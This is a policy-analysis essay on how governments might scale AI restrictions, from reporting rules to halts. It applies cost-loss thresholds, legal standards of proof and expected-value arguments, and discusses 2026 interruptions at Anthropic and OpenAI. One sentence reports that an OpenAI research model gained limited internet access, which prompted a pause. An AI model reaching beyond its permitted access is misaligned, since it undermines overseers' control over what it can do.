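In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind China because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could therefore give up part of its speed and still keep pace. This argument depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips.

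Enforcement creates administrative work for companies and government. Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, a company would log every task run on its chips, classify each one by whether it improves capabilities, and publish totals for an independent auditor to check. Larsen and Dean admit that "capabilities" work is hard to define. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period needs such records, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips.

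A waiting period also needs rules for when it starts, which models it covers and when it can end early. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang suggests that the wait should start when a company sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model. A model would have to wait if it was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by making many small upgrades. The auditor could end the wait early in an emergency.

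The last drawback is precedent. Later officials with worse motives can use a power that a government created for a real danger. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only through a defined process that prevents arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still rather give the government this power than leave the decision to the companies.

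### Two interruptions in 2026

The concern about precedent has some basis in recent events. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, 2026) concluded that the government was in effect licensing AI models, although a presidential order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

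The 19-day withdrawal does not appear to have seriously harmed Anthropic. Rojas notes that the company released one new model in September, one in October and two in November.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Parrack estimates that forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and lose little time overall. But that is true only if slower work would have prevented the accidents, which nobody can observe.

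Neither episode closely resembles a waiting period or a cap. The order against Anthropic took products away from customers, whereas a waiting period or cap would restrict research and leave products on sale. OpenAI's pause restricted research, but the company chose it and could end it. Each interruption affected one company while its rivals kept working, so we can learn little from it about a rule for the whole industry. Interruptions of 11 or 19 days are also too short to show whether a long halt would drive away investors, let China catch up or noticeably delay a medicine.

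### What the extra time is for

A delay reduces harm only if people do something useful with it. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the six-week delay had helped Anthropic shift staff to monitoring and security work, and that it had also helped the company uncover and repair more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. These are signs of effort, but they don't measure how much the risk fell. Anthropic could also have done some of this work without delaying the model.

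The value of a delay depends on how close the safeguards are to being ready. Suppose dangerous capabilities would arrive in 12 months. If adequate safeguards would take 14 months, a two-month delay would give enough time to finish them. If they would take five years, the same delay would achieve very little by itself, and if they would take ten months, no delay would be needed.

Governments don't know which case they are in, so a fixed number of days may be a poor target. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A government could also keep a delay in place until the work is finished, but it would need someone other than the company to judge whether the work was good enough.

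## How the costs of false alarms and missed warnings set a threshold for each measure

People who rely on weather forecasts face the same choice between false alarms and missed warnings as governments do, but on a smaller scale. For about a century, meteorologists have had a simple rule for how likely a danger must be before a precaution is worth taking.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a council must decide whether to grit its roads tonight. Gritting costs C. If the council leaves the roads alone and ice forms, accidents and delays cost L. If the probability of ice is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so gritting is cheaper when C is less than pL. In other words:

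act if p > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Thompson's *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (1972) calls C/L a "critical ratio" and cites the formal derivation that Thompson and Brier published in 1955.

If gritting costs £10,000 and an icy night on untreated roads costs £80,000, the council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%, which is the first cost divided by the second. Richardson reports the same ratio from a study of real road gritting. Other studies put the ratio at 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchard owners (an estimate by the meteorologist Allan Murphy) and 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft. With ratios this low, people should take precautions that usually turn out to be unnecessary.

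*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to influenza. One forecasting model gave a 38.5% chance of a severe American flu season in 2015 and a 54.5% chance in 2017. Only the 2017 season was severe. A health agency with a cost-loss ratio of 0.3 would have prepared both times, with a false alarm in 2015. An agency with a ratio of 0.5 would have prepared only in 2017, and one with a ratio of 0.6 would have prepared in neither year and missed the severe season.

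The rule assumes that a measure prevents the whole loss, but a waiting period or a cap on computing power would prevent only part of it. If a measure costs C and averts a share e of a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss, p, is above C / (eL). For a measure that averts a tenth of the loss, the probability must therefore be ten times as high as for one that averts all of it at the same cost.

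The rule also minimises average expense over many decisions, but a government may face this one only once. Laugesen (2023) criticises the standard method of valuing forecasts for assuming that users don't mind risk. The usual remedy is to measure C and L by how bad the outcomes are instead of in money. A catastrophe that a country can't recover from then counts for more than its repair bill, and a delayed medicine for more than its lost sales.

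### Thresholds for five measures

A government choosing among several measures needs a threshold for each. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, extended the cost-loss approach to graded precautions by calculating the expected expense of each option and choosing the option with the lowest. The same method works for the response ladder.

Let c₁ be the cost of the mildest measure, c₂ the cost of the first two together, and so on, and let e₁, e₂ and so on be the shares of the loss they avert. A government that goes as far as rung i should expect a total expense of:

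cᵢ + pL(1 − eᵢ)

Going up one more rung adds to the cost of restriction and reduces the expected loss. Rung i is worth adding when:

p > (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) / [L(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)]

The next table uses invented numbers. L, the average loss if dangerous acceleration is under way and the government does nothing, is 1,000 in whatever unit officials use to compare harms. Because L is an average, it already allows for the chance that things turn out well anyway. For example, a one-in-five chance of losing 5,000, and otherwise nothing, gives an L of 1,000.

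| Measure | Total cost so far | Share of loss averted so far | Extra cost | Extra loss averted if the danger is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Outside evaluators | 4 | 0.05 | 3 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Waiting period | 20 | 0.15 | 16 | 100 | 0.16 |
| Cap on computing power | 80 | 0.35 | 60 | 200 | 0.30 |
| Halt | 250 | 0.60 | 170 | 250 | 0.68 |

An official who thinks there is a 25% chance of dangerous acceleration should support every measure up to the waiting period. The expected total cost of doing so is 232.5, compared with 241.5 for stopping at evaluators, 242.5 for adding a cap and 250 for doing nothing. These differences are small, so near a threshold, a government's choice of side matters little. A halt would be a much bigger mistake, with an expected cost of 350.

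Comparing a halt only with doing nothing can justify it too soon. In this example, a halt beats doing nothing once the probability exceeds 250/600, or about 42%. But the cap averts more than half as much harm as a halt for less than a third of the cost. At a probability of 50%, the average total cost is 500 for doing nothing, 450 for a halt and 405 for the cap. A halt's extra protection is worth its extra cost only when the probability is above 68%.

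### A measure that is never the best choice

Now suppose the total cost at the waiting-period rung is 50 instead of 20. Adding the waiting period to outside evaluators then costs an extra 46 and averts an extra 100, so its threshold rises to 0.46. Moving from there to a cap costs only 30 more and averts another 200, so the cap's threshold is 0.15. The cap is therefore already well worth adding by the time the waiting period is.

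When thresholds come out in the wrong order like this, the government should skip the waiting period, because it is not the cheapest option at any probability, and compare the cap directly with evaluators. The cap costs 76 more than evaluators and averts 300 more, so the government should switch from evaluators to the cap at a probability of about 0.25. At that probability, evaluators and the cap each have an expected expense of about 245, compared with about 265 for the waiting period.

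The waiting period is never the best choice once the total cost at its rung exceeds about 29. A government might well mistakenly choose it anyway, because a moderate measure looks like a natural compromise between a mild one and a severe one. A waiting period that needs nearly as much monitoring as a cap but leaves most research untouched could be a poor compromise. It could still be useful if the cap were unavailable for legal or political reasons.

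### How strong the evidence must be

The thresholds apply to the posterior probability. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, restates them as a minimum strength of evidence. If t is the threshold for a measure and the prior is π, the government should take the measure when:

likelihood ratio > [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − π) / π]

The left-hand bracket depends on the costs of the two kinds of error, and the right-hand one on how unlikely the danger seemed beforehand. For the thresholds of 0.05 to 0.68, the necessary likelihood ratios are:

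| Measure | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 5.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Outside evaluators | 11 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Waiting period | 19 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Cap on computing power | 42 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Halt | 210 | 19 | 5.0 |

A figure below 1 means that the measure is already worth taking, unless new evidence points the other way. Someone with a prior of 10% should support reporting even before seeing any evidence. After a company report with a likelihood ratio of 3, that person should also support a waiting period, but not a cap. Given the same report, someone with a prior of 1% should still support none of the measures, while someone with a prior of 30% should support a cap.

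Hidden evidence can also change which measure an official supports. If the likelihood ratios invented earlier for METR's assessment (6 with the hidden data, about 2.2 without it) applied to dangerous acceleration, an official with a prior of 10% would support a cap after seeing the data but only a waiting period after reading the redacted report.

A government that lowers its cut-off for acting will miss fewer real events but respond to more false alarms. Richardson measures this trade-off with the hit rate, which is the share of real events that trigger action, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-events that do. Suppose officials track a single noisy index of research speed, whose readings follow a bell curve and average one standard deviation higher if dangerous acceleration is under way. If they start with a 10% probability that it is, the cut-off for a waiting period gives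 a hit rate of 48% and a false alarm rate of 15%. The cut-off for a cap gives rates of 20% and 3%, and the cut-off for a halt gives a hit rate under 1%.

A government that followed the rule with an index this weak would almost never order a halt, even when it should. Lowering the cut-off wouldn't help, because it would add too many false alarms at 170 each. With a better index, whose two averages were two standard deviations apart, the hit rate for a halt would rise to 32% and the false alarm rate would still be below 1%.

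### Which mistake is worse

Many people who favour early action argue that a government should always act, because a false alarm wastes some time and money while a missed warning could be a catastrophe. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make a more careful version of this argument in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They write that where harm can spread quickly through connected systems, the harm from delay often multiplies while the losses from early action only add up. Their example is a border closure, which works much better before a disease has spread. They don't conclude that governments should always act, and they acknowledge the criticism that precaution can forgo the gains from new technology.

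The argument works well for reporting. In the invented example, an unnecessary reporting rule costs 1. Failing to have the rule when the danger is real costs 19, because the rule would have averted a loss of 20 at a cost of 1. A missed warning is therefore 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is a 1 in 20 chance that the danger is real. If a missed warning were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1 in 100, but it would reach zero only if false alarms cost nothing.

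For a halt, by contrast, a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a missed warning. Going from a cap to a halt costs 170 if the danger is not real. If the danger is real, failing to do so costs a net 80, because the halt would have averted 250 but cost 170. So even when a catastrophe would be far worse than any restriction, the last and most costly restriction can still do more harm than good.

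Restriction can also cause large losses. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of letting a less careful rival take the lead, causing a loss of 1,000. The halt's expected cost rises by 100, from 250 to 350, and its threshold becomes 270/250, or 1.08. Because the threshold is above 1, even certainty about dangerous acceleration would not justify a halt. If the rival's lead did harm only when dangerous acceleration was under way, the extra loss would instead reduce the share averted from 0.60 to 0.50, and the threshold would be 1.13. Delays to new medicines could also push the threshold above 1 if officials put the halt's total cost at more than 330.

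The example shows that "always act" also requires assuming that the action itself can't do serious damage. This is reasonable for reporting but doubtful for a long halt by one country. A halt may still be a good idea, because a rival would be less likely to take the lead if China slowed down too, as the AI Futures Project expects.

Exaggerating the danger can also lead to worse decisions. Gerlee and colleagues compare two forecasts that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. Standard accuracy scores would rate them equally, but they lead to different decisions. Following the higher forecast costs C − pL more on average than following the lower one, where p is the true probability. For example, the step from evaluators to a waiting period costs 16 and averts a loss of 100. If the true probability is 10%, following the higher forecast costs an extra 6 on average. If it is 30%,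 following the higher forecast saves an average of 14.

### Two attempts to put numbers on the choice

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk from AI is worth taking for its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a constant yearly risk of human extinction. Using AI for another year is worthwhile if the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times a person's yearly consumption. The break-even risk today, which is a cost-loss ratio, is therefore 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year.

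How long the risk is worth taking depends on how much people value becoming richer. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, a 1% yearly risk of extinction is worth taking for 40 years. Over that time, consumption would rise 55-fold and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop at once. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the 1% risk is worth taking for only about four and a half years, which brings the total risk to 4%.

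Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society adopts AI once and faces all of the risk immediately. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, as economists often assume, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9% or 1.9%, depending on how fast it falls. If AI also halves death rates, these limits rise to 29% and 26.5%, because longer lives and avoided extinction are both measured in years of life. The yearly risks of 1% and 2% are illustrative, and Jones calls them "completely made up".

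*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a much higher limit by assuming much longer lives. It supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the alternative is never to build superintelligence, launching it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it raised the average to only 60 remaining years, the limit would be 33%.

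The limits in these two works range from under 2% to 97% entirely because of different assumptions about how good life with AI would be and how much that matters, not because of evidence about how dangerous AI is. Bostrom's calculation also counts only people alive now. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasises that other important factors would affect an overall judgement. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

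Both limits compare using AI with giving it up, so neither is a threshold for a temporary measure. Delaying AI sacrifices far less than giving it up. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If launching now carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk by more than about two percentage points. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would cause a 126-day delay, which would have to reduce the risk by about 0.7 points to be worthwhile.

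When Bostrom allows for progress in safety research, the best delay is often a few years or less. He expects safety research to be most productive just after the first capable systems exist, because researchers can then test the systems themselves. He therefore recommends fast development followed by a short pause before full use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, the best policy is to launch early when systems pass and wait longer when they fail. Houlden (2024) also added the option of pausing to Jones's model from *The A.I. Dilemma*. After a coding error was corrected in August 2025, the results showed that pauses were optimal under some assumptions.

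A government can also reduce the risk without slowing AI down. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than average output per person in a year. If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and spending can remove up to half of it, the best level of spending is 15.8% of national output a year. In most of the cases Jones considers, the best level is at least 1%. It falls to zero when the risk is low and the spending doesn't work well, so a large potential loss does not by itself justify an ineffective measure.

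### When the inputs are wrong by a factor of ten

Nobody knows L to within a factor of ten. The table shows how the thresholds change if L is 100 or 10,000 instead of 1,000 and the costs stay the same.

| Measure | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Outside evaluators | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Waiting period | Never | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Cap on computing power | Never | 0.30 | 0.030 |
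| Halt | Never | 0.68 | 0.068 |

An official who puts the probability of dangerous acceleration at 25% should do nothing if L is 100, impose a waiting period if it is 1,000, and order a halt if it is 10,000. Doubling the probability to 50% with L at 1,000 would move the official only one step, from a waiting period to a cap. Two officials who disagree about a halt may therefore be disagreeing about L rather than the evidence.

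Averaging over the uncertainty about L supports stronger measures. If L is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000, its average is 5,050, and the threshold for a halt falls to about 13%. Almost all of that average comes from the larger figure, and very large losses tend to dominate an average even when they are unlikely.

Errors in e affect the thresholds in the same way as errors in L, because the formula multiplies the two. If every measure averts only a tenth of what officials expect, the thresholds are those in the column for L = 100. An error in e for a single measure can also remove that measure from the ladder. If the waiting period adds 0.01 to the share averted instead of 0.10, it is never worth its extra cost of 16, and the government should again go straight from evaluators to a cap, at a threshold of about 25%.

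Such an error is quite possible, because e depends heavily on how productive safety research is, as Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan takes the paper's main assumptions from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and then considers a company that puts all its computing power into safety research for a while, then develops AI at the usual pace. This could reduce the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

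That result holds only if safety research is productive enough. Gan's regulator wants to keep the monthly risk near 1% and to delay AI by no more than a year, which is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, no policy can achieve both. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government that sets a threshold for a waiting period or a halt is partly guessing how quickly safety researchers will succeed.

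## Whether intrusiveness should follow the strength of the evidence or the size of the stakes

If a government has to choose once and will learn nothing more afterwards, it should decide how heavily to restrict AI companies based only on the probability of dangerous acceleration multiplied by the possible loss. In that case, people who would support heavy restrictions only with strong evidence overlook the size of the loss, and people who think the possible loss is so great that weak evidence is enough overlook the probability.

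The earlier formula for expected total expense also works when intrusiveness, x, varies smoothly. With c(x) as the cost and e(x) as the share of the loss averted, it becomes:

c(x) + pL[1 − e(x)]

As long as extra intrusion gets steadily more expensive and less useful, this expense is lowest where a little more intrusion would cost exactly as much as it saves:

p·L·e′(x) = c′(x)

Here e′(x) and c′(x) are the rates at which the averted share and the cost rise with x. The probability p and the loss L appear only as a product, so a 10% chance of losing 1,000 calls for the same response as a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000. On the illustrative ladder from the previous section, reporting is justified in both cases, using outside evaluators breaks even, and a waiting period is not justified because it would cost an extra 16 to avert an expected loss of 10.

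American courts have used the same arithmetic to define negligence. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, cites Judge Learned Hand's rule that a person is negligent if the cost of an accident times its probability exceeds the cost of avoiding it.

The equivalence assumes that each measure works equally well against a moderate danger and an enormous one, which may be false. It also assumes that officials know p and L equally well, that nobody is trying to mislead them, and that they will never learn anything new.

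### What later evidence changes

Suppose an inquiry could establish for certain, before any harm occurred, whether dangerous acceleration was under way. The government would then order a halt only if it was. With a 10% chance of losing 1,000, it would order a halt one time in ten, and its expected expense would fall from 99 to 65. With a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000, it would order a halt one time in a thousand, and its expected expense would fall from 99 to about 40. The inquiry is worth more in the second case because acting without it would nearly always be unnecessary.

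Most evidence is less conclusive. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if dangerous acceleration is under way as if it is not. It would raise a probability of 10% to about 53%, which justifies a cap on computing power on the illustrative ladder. It would raise a probability of 0.1% to only about 1%, but with a loss of 100,000 that is enough to justify a halt. The government would then go straight from requiring reporting to ordering a halt, despite a 99% chance that the danger is absent. A policy that relies on a small probability of a huge loss can therefore change drastically with each new piece of evidence.

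### Why estimates of the stakes tend to be too high

Officials can correct their estimates if they see that research isn't speeding up. But a bad estimate of L may go uncorrected for years, because they can't observe the loss from a catastrophe that has never happened.

The way officials come across these estimates makes things worse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when none of the estimates is biased. This is because the highest estimate is likely to be one that happened to be too high.

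The same thing happens when the largest claims about danger get the most attention. Suppose three research groups each estimate the loss from a different danger, and all three dangers are equally bad. The groups' errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of three. The largest estimate will typically be about 2.5 times too high. With thirty groups, it will typically be about nine times too high, even though no group has exaggerated.

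A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that it is a mistake to believe the highest estimate, though not necessarily to choose it. The inflated figure may do no harm if a government only wants to know which danger to study first, but it does harm when officials weigh it against the cost of a halt. Opponents of a halt can make the same mistake by trusting the largest available estimate of its cost.

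Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight. Suppose officials would have guessed a loss of 1,000 and a new study estimates 100,000. If they consider the guess and the study equally reliable, they should move halfway to the study's figure on a logarithmic scale, to 10,000. If the study's standard error is twice the spread of their own guess, they should move only a fifth of the way, to about 2,500. These are central estimates, and the average loss, which the cost-loss rule uses, would be somewhat higher.

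Selection can also bias estimates of acceleration. van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that focusing only on statistically significant results exaggerates effect sizes, and does so more when studies are less able to detect a real effect. A newspaper that reports only the most striking speed-ups will therefore mislead its readers about the pace of AI research. Next year's data can reveal that error, but there will be no comparable way to discover an error in L.

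L is also easier to manipulate. On the illustrative ladder, a halt is worth adding when pL is above 680. Someone who wants a halt but can't credibly claim more than a 1% chance of dangerous acceleration need only claim a loss above 68,000. An opponent who thinks the right figure is 10,000 can't cite a measurement to support it.

### How much evidence there is

Evidence can be strong because it points clearly in one direction or because there is a lot of it. The economist John Maynard Keynes separated the two in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*. The probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its *weight* depends on how much relevant evidence there is. A new piece of evidence can raise or lower the probability, but Keynes thought it always adds weight.

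For example, two officials might both put the chance of dangerous acceleration at 10%, one because it occurred in 1 of 10 comparable cases and the other because it occurred in 100 of 1,000. (No such records exist for AI.) If one more dangerous case comes to light, the first official's estimate rises to 18%, while the second's stays at about 10%. Keynes later distinguished "very uncertain" from "very improbable" in a remark that *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) examines.

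In a one-time choice, the two officials should do the same thing, because p is the same for both. Keynes was unsure how important weight is. Weight matters more when a government can revise its decision, because an estimate based on little evidence is likely to change. The first official therefore has more reason than the second to prefer measures that are easy to reverse and to look for more cases.

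According to *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments*, the economist Jochen Runde disputes Keynes's claim that evidence always adds weight, arguing that new evidence can reveal that we know less than we thought. METR's redacted report on Anthropic may be an example, because it also showed readers how much they couldn't see.

### What the law requires before an intrusion

Legal systems have long tied how far the state may intrude to how strong its evidence is. American police need only reasonable suspicion to stop and frisk someone, but they need probable cause, a stronger standard, to arrest someone or search a house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives approximate probabilities for the standards of proof that courts use at trial.

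| Standard | What it typically permits | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Stopping and frisking a person | No agreed figure |
| Probable cause | An arrest, or a search of a house | No agreed figure |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Civil liability | Above 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to hospital against their will | 75% to 80% |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal punishment | 90% or 95% |

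The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin wants courts to apply this idea more consistently. Under the "proportionality principle", reviewed in *Do We Need a New Fourth Amendment?*, a court would first assess how intrusive an investigative technique is and then demand a matching degree of certainty. *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine* argues that the US Supreme Court already does something similar without admitting it, because it considers the degree of intrusion when deciding whether police had probable cause.

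These standards look as if they depend only on evidence, but one can derive them from the costs of error. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13* (2012) sets out the derivation that Kaplan published in 1968. Let P be the probability of guilt, D<sub>g</sub> the harm of acquitting a guilty person and D<sub>i</sub> the harm of convicting an innocent one. A court should convict when P·D<sub>g</sub> is greater than (1 − P)·D<sub>i</sub>, or:

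P > 1 / (1 + D<sub>g</sub>/D<sub>i</sub>)

If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as people often assume in civil cases, it is 50%. Kaplan's formula is the cost-loss rule in different symbols. For the illustrative waiting period, a false alarm does 16 units of harm and a missed warning does a net 84, so the threshold is again 16%.

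Kaplan's formula also shows why higher stakes don't always call for less proof. A wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal are both worse in a murder trial than in a theft trial. If both are ten times as bad, the threshold for conviction stays the same. Higher stakes lower the threshold only when they increase the harm of a missed warning by a larger factor than the harm of a false alarm.

Copying legal standards of proof into AI policy can also mislead, because a plaintiff in a civil case may prove each part of a claim separately. Dangerous acceleration requires both that AI is driving the progress and that the progress is outrunning safeguards. If each is 70% likely and they are independent, each passes a 50% test, but the probability that both are true is only 49%. A threshold for restricting companies should therefore apply to the whole hypothesis.

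Kaplow, a Harvard legal scholar, objects to basing standards of proof only on the costs of wrongly imposing liability and wrongly failing to impose it. A doctor can choose a treatment by weighing the costs of error, but a legal rule also changes how people behave before any case comes to court. If a bad reading on an indicator will trigger a cap, a company has a reason to stop measuring that indicator.

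### When high stakes relax the standard

Public health law often puts less emphasis on individual proof. Officials can quarantine people who have been exposed to a dangerous disease without showing that any particular person is infected. Kolt and colleagues propose similar flexibility for AI, so that regulators could tighten safety standards after worrying interim test results, without waiting for the final ones. They accept that this means acting on incomplete information.

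Courts have been more cautious about the police. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told Miami police that a young man at a bus stop was carrying a gun. The court held unanimously that the tip alone did not justify a stop and frisk, and refused to make an exception for firearms. But it left open whether a tip about a greater danger, such as a bomb, might justify a search without any sign that the caller was reliable.

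American free speech law once went much further. In 1950, Judge Hand had to decide whether the government could imprison leaders of the Communist Party for advocating revolution. The older test required a "clear and present danger", and few communists were calling for immediate violence. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States* recounts that Hand instead asked whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction. This is almost identical to pL. The Supreme Court adopted Hand's test in 1951 and upheld the convictions.

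*Gravity of the Evil Test* (Steiner, 2009), in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, describes a test under which even a small probability of harm could justify suppressing speech if the supposed harm was grave enough. Justice William Douglas later complained that the threats had been "often loud but always puny". Since 1969, the government has had to show that a speaker intended to bring about lawless action that was imminent and likely.

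Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, defends requiring a minimum probability of harm to counter two problems that lead courts to allow too much restriction. The government usually knows more about a supposed threat than the court does, and judges, like other people, tend to overestimate unlikely dangers that provoke strong emotions.

Only half of Masur's argument applies to AI. An AI takeover is an emotional subject, but AI companies know more about their own research than the government does. Requiring strong evidence protects citizens against a state that holds secrets, but in AI policy it could protect the companies, because they hold the secrets.

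### Whether companies can demand the same proof as people

Much of the case for demanding strong evidence rests on what the state can do to people. Convicting someone of a crime declares them blameworthy and may send them to prison for years. A company can't go to prison, and imposing a waiting period on it doesn't imply wrongdoing.

The MIT notes describe another difference between criminal and civil cases. When the evidence of a crime is weak, a court can decline to punish anyone. After an accident, somebody has to bear the cost, and if the court doesn't make the defendant pay, the victim does. Regulating AI is more like the accident case, because the public carries the risk if the government doesn't restrict a company.

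Page illustrates this with an anti-nausea drug that may cause birth defects. A 50% standard of proof seems right for a single $1 million lawsuit considered alone, because a mistake costs $1 million whichever side it favours. But manufacturers also use the verdict to decide whether to sell similar drugs. Such a drug might harm 1,000 children, at $1 million each, and bring 10 million women relief worth $30 each. Society would be risking $1 billion for a benefit of $300 million, so it should prefer precaution once the probability of harm is above 30%. On this view, the standard of proof for a hazardous product should vary with the hazard.

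Courts have occasionally accepted much weaker proof against companies than they would against a person. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman's cancer had been linked to a drug that several companies sold, but nobody could tell which company had made the doses in question, so the court assigned liability by market share.

Most people are reluctant to hold someone liable on statistics alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which a bus hits a woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. The odds are four to one that the company is responsible, yet few people think this should be enough to win a lawsuit. One explanation is that the statistic would be the same whatever the company had done. A verdict based on it would also penalise the company for being large.

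A catastrophe would be just as bad whether a particular AI company had automated all of its research or none of it, so the size of the stakes can't show why a government should make that company stop while its rivals continue. This objection is much weaker against a rule that covers every company. A government should therefore need more evidence for an order against one company, like the one that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, than for an industry-wide waiting period.

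Restrictions on companies also affect employees, customers and patients waiting for new medicines, but c(x) already includes those losses. A company can reasonably ask for published reasons, equal treatment and a chance to appeal, but not for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Three designs for the same case

Imagine that officials put the probability of dangerous acceleration at 10%. A worrying report raises it to 25%, and a reassuring audit later lowers it to 8%. Throughout, one group of experts puts the loss at 1,000 and another at 100,000. The government could organise its response in three ways:

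- **Evidence-led:** each measure has a fixed probability threshold. The thresholds here are those of the illustrative ladder, from 5% for reporting to 68% for a halt.
- **Stakes-led:** the government requires only a minimum probability, here 1%, and then chooses the measure that would be best at that minimum. It introduces reporting if the loss is above 5,000 and a halt if it is above 68,000.
- **Hybrid:** officials use the stakes to decide which measures to prepare, and the probability thresholds to decide which to impose.

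| Design | At 10% | After the report, at 25% | After the audit, at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-led | Reporting, perhaps evaluators | Reporting, evaluators and a waiting period | Reporting |
| Stakes-led, with a loss of 1,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Stakes-led, with a loss of 100,000 | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Hybrid | As evidence-led, with a cap and a halt ready for use | As evidence-led, with a cap and a halt ready for use | As evidence-led, with a cap and a halt ready for use |

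Tying intrusiveness to the strength of the evidence lets governments tighten or relax measures as the evidence changes, and companies know in advance what to expect. The biggest weakness of this approach is that the evidence may arrive too late or never be seen outside the company. Counting expected acceleration, as Anthropic's threshold does, only partly solves this.

A government could reduce this problem by making missing evidence count against the company that withholds it. Some legal scholars suggest something similar when a party presents suspiciously little evidence. The government could also require companies to justify going ahead. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) finds that highly critical decisions need highly detailed supporting arguments, and applies this to decisions to deploy AI.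 A company would then have to supply more evidence of safety when the stakes are higher. Some precautionary principles take this idea much further.

The stakes-led design lets governments act before the evidence is conclusive. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post from the blog Reflective Altruism, describes the argument behind it. Even if someone gives 99% credence to a model in which the stakes are low, 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. The post calls this argument the "nontrivial probability gambit".

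Under this design, the choice between doing nothing and ordering a halt depends entirely on which experts the government believes about L, the number officials know least about. The design also has no natural way to end a restriction. In the example, the audit cuts the probability by two thirds, yet the halt stays in place.

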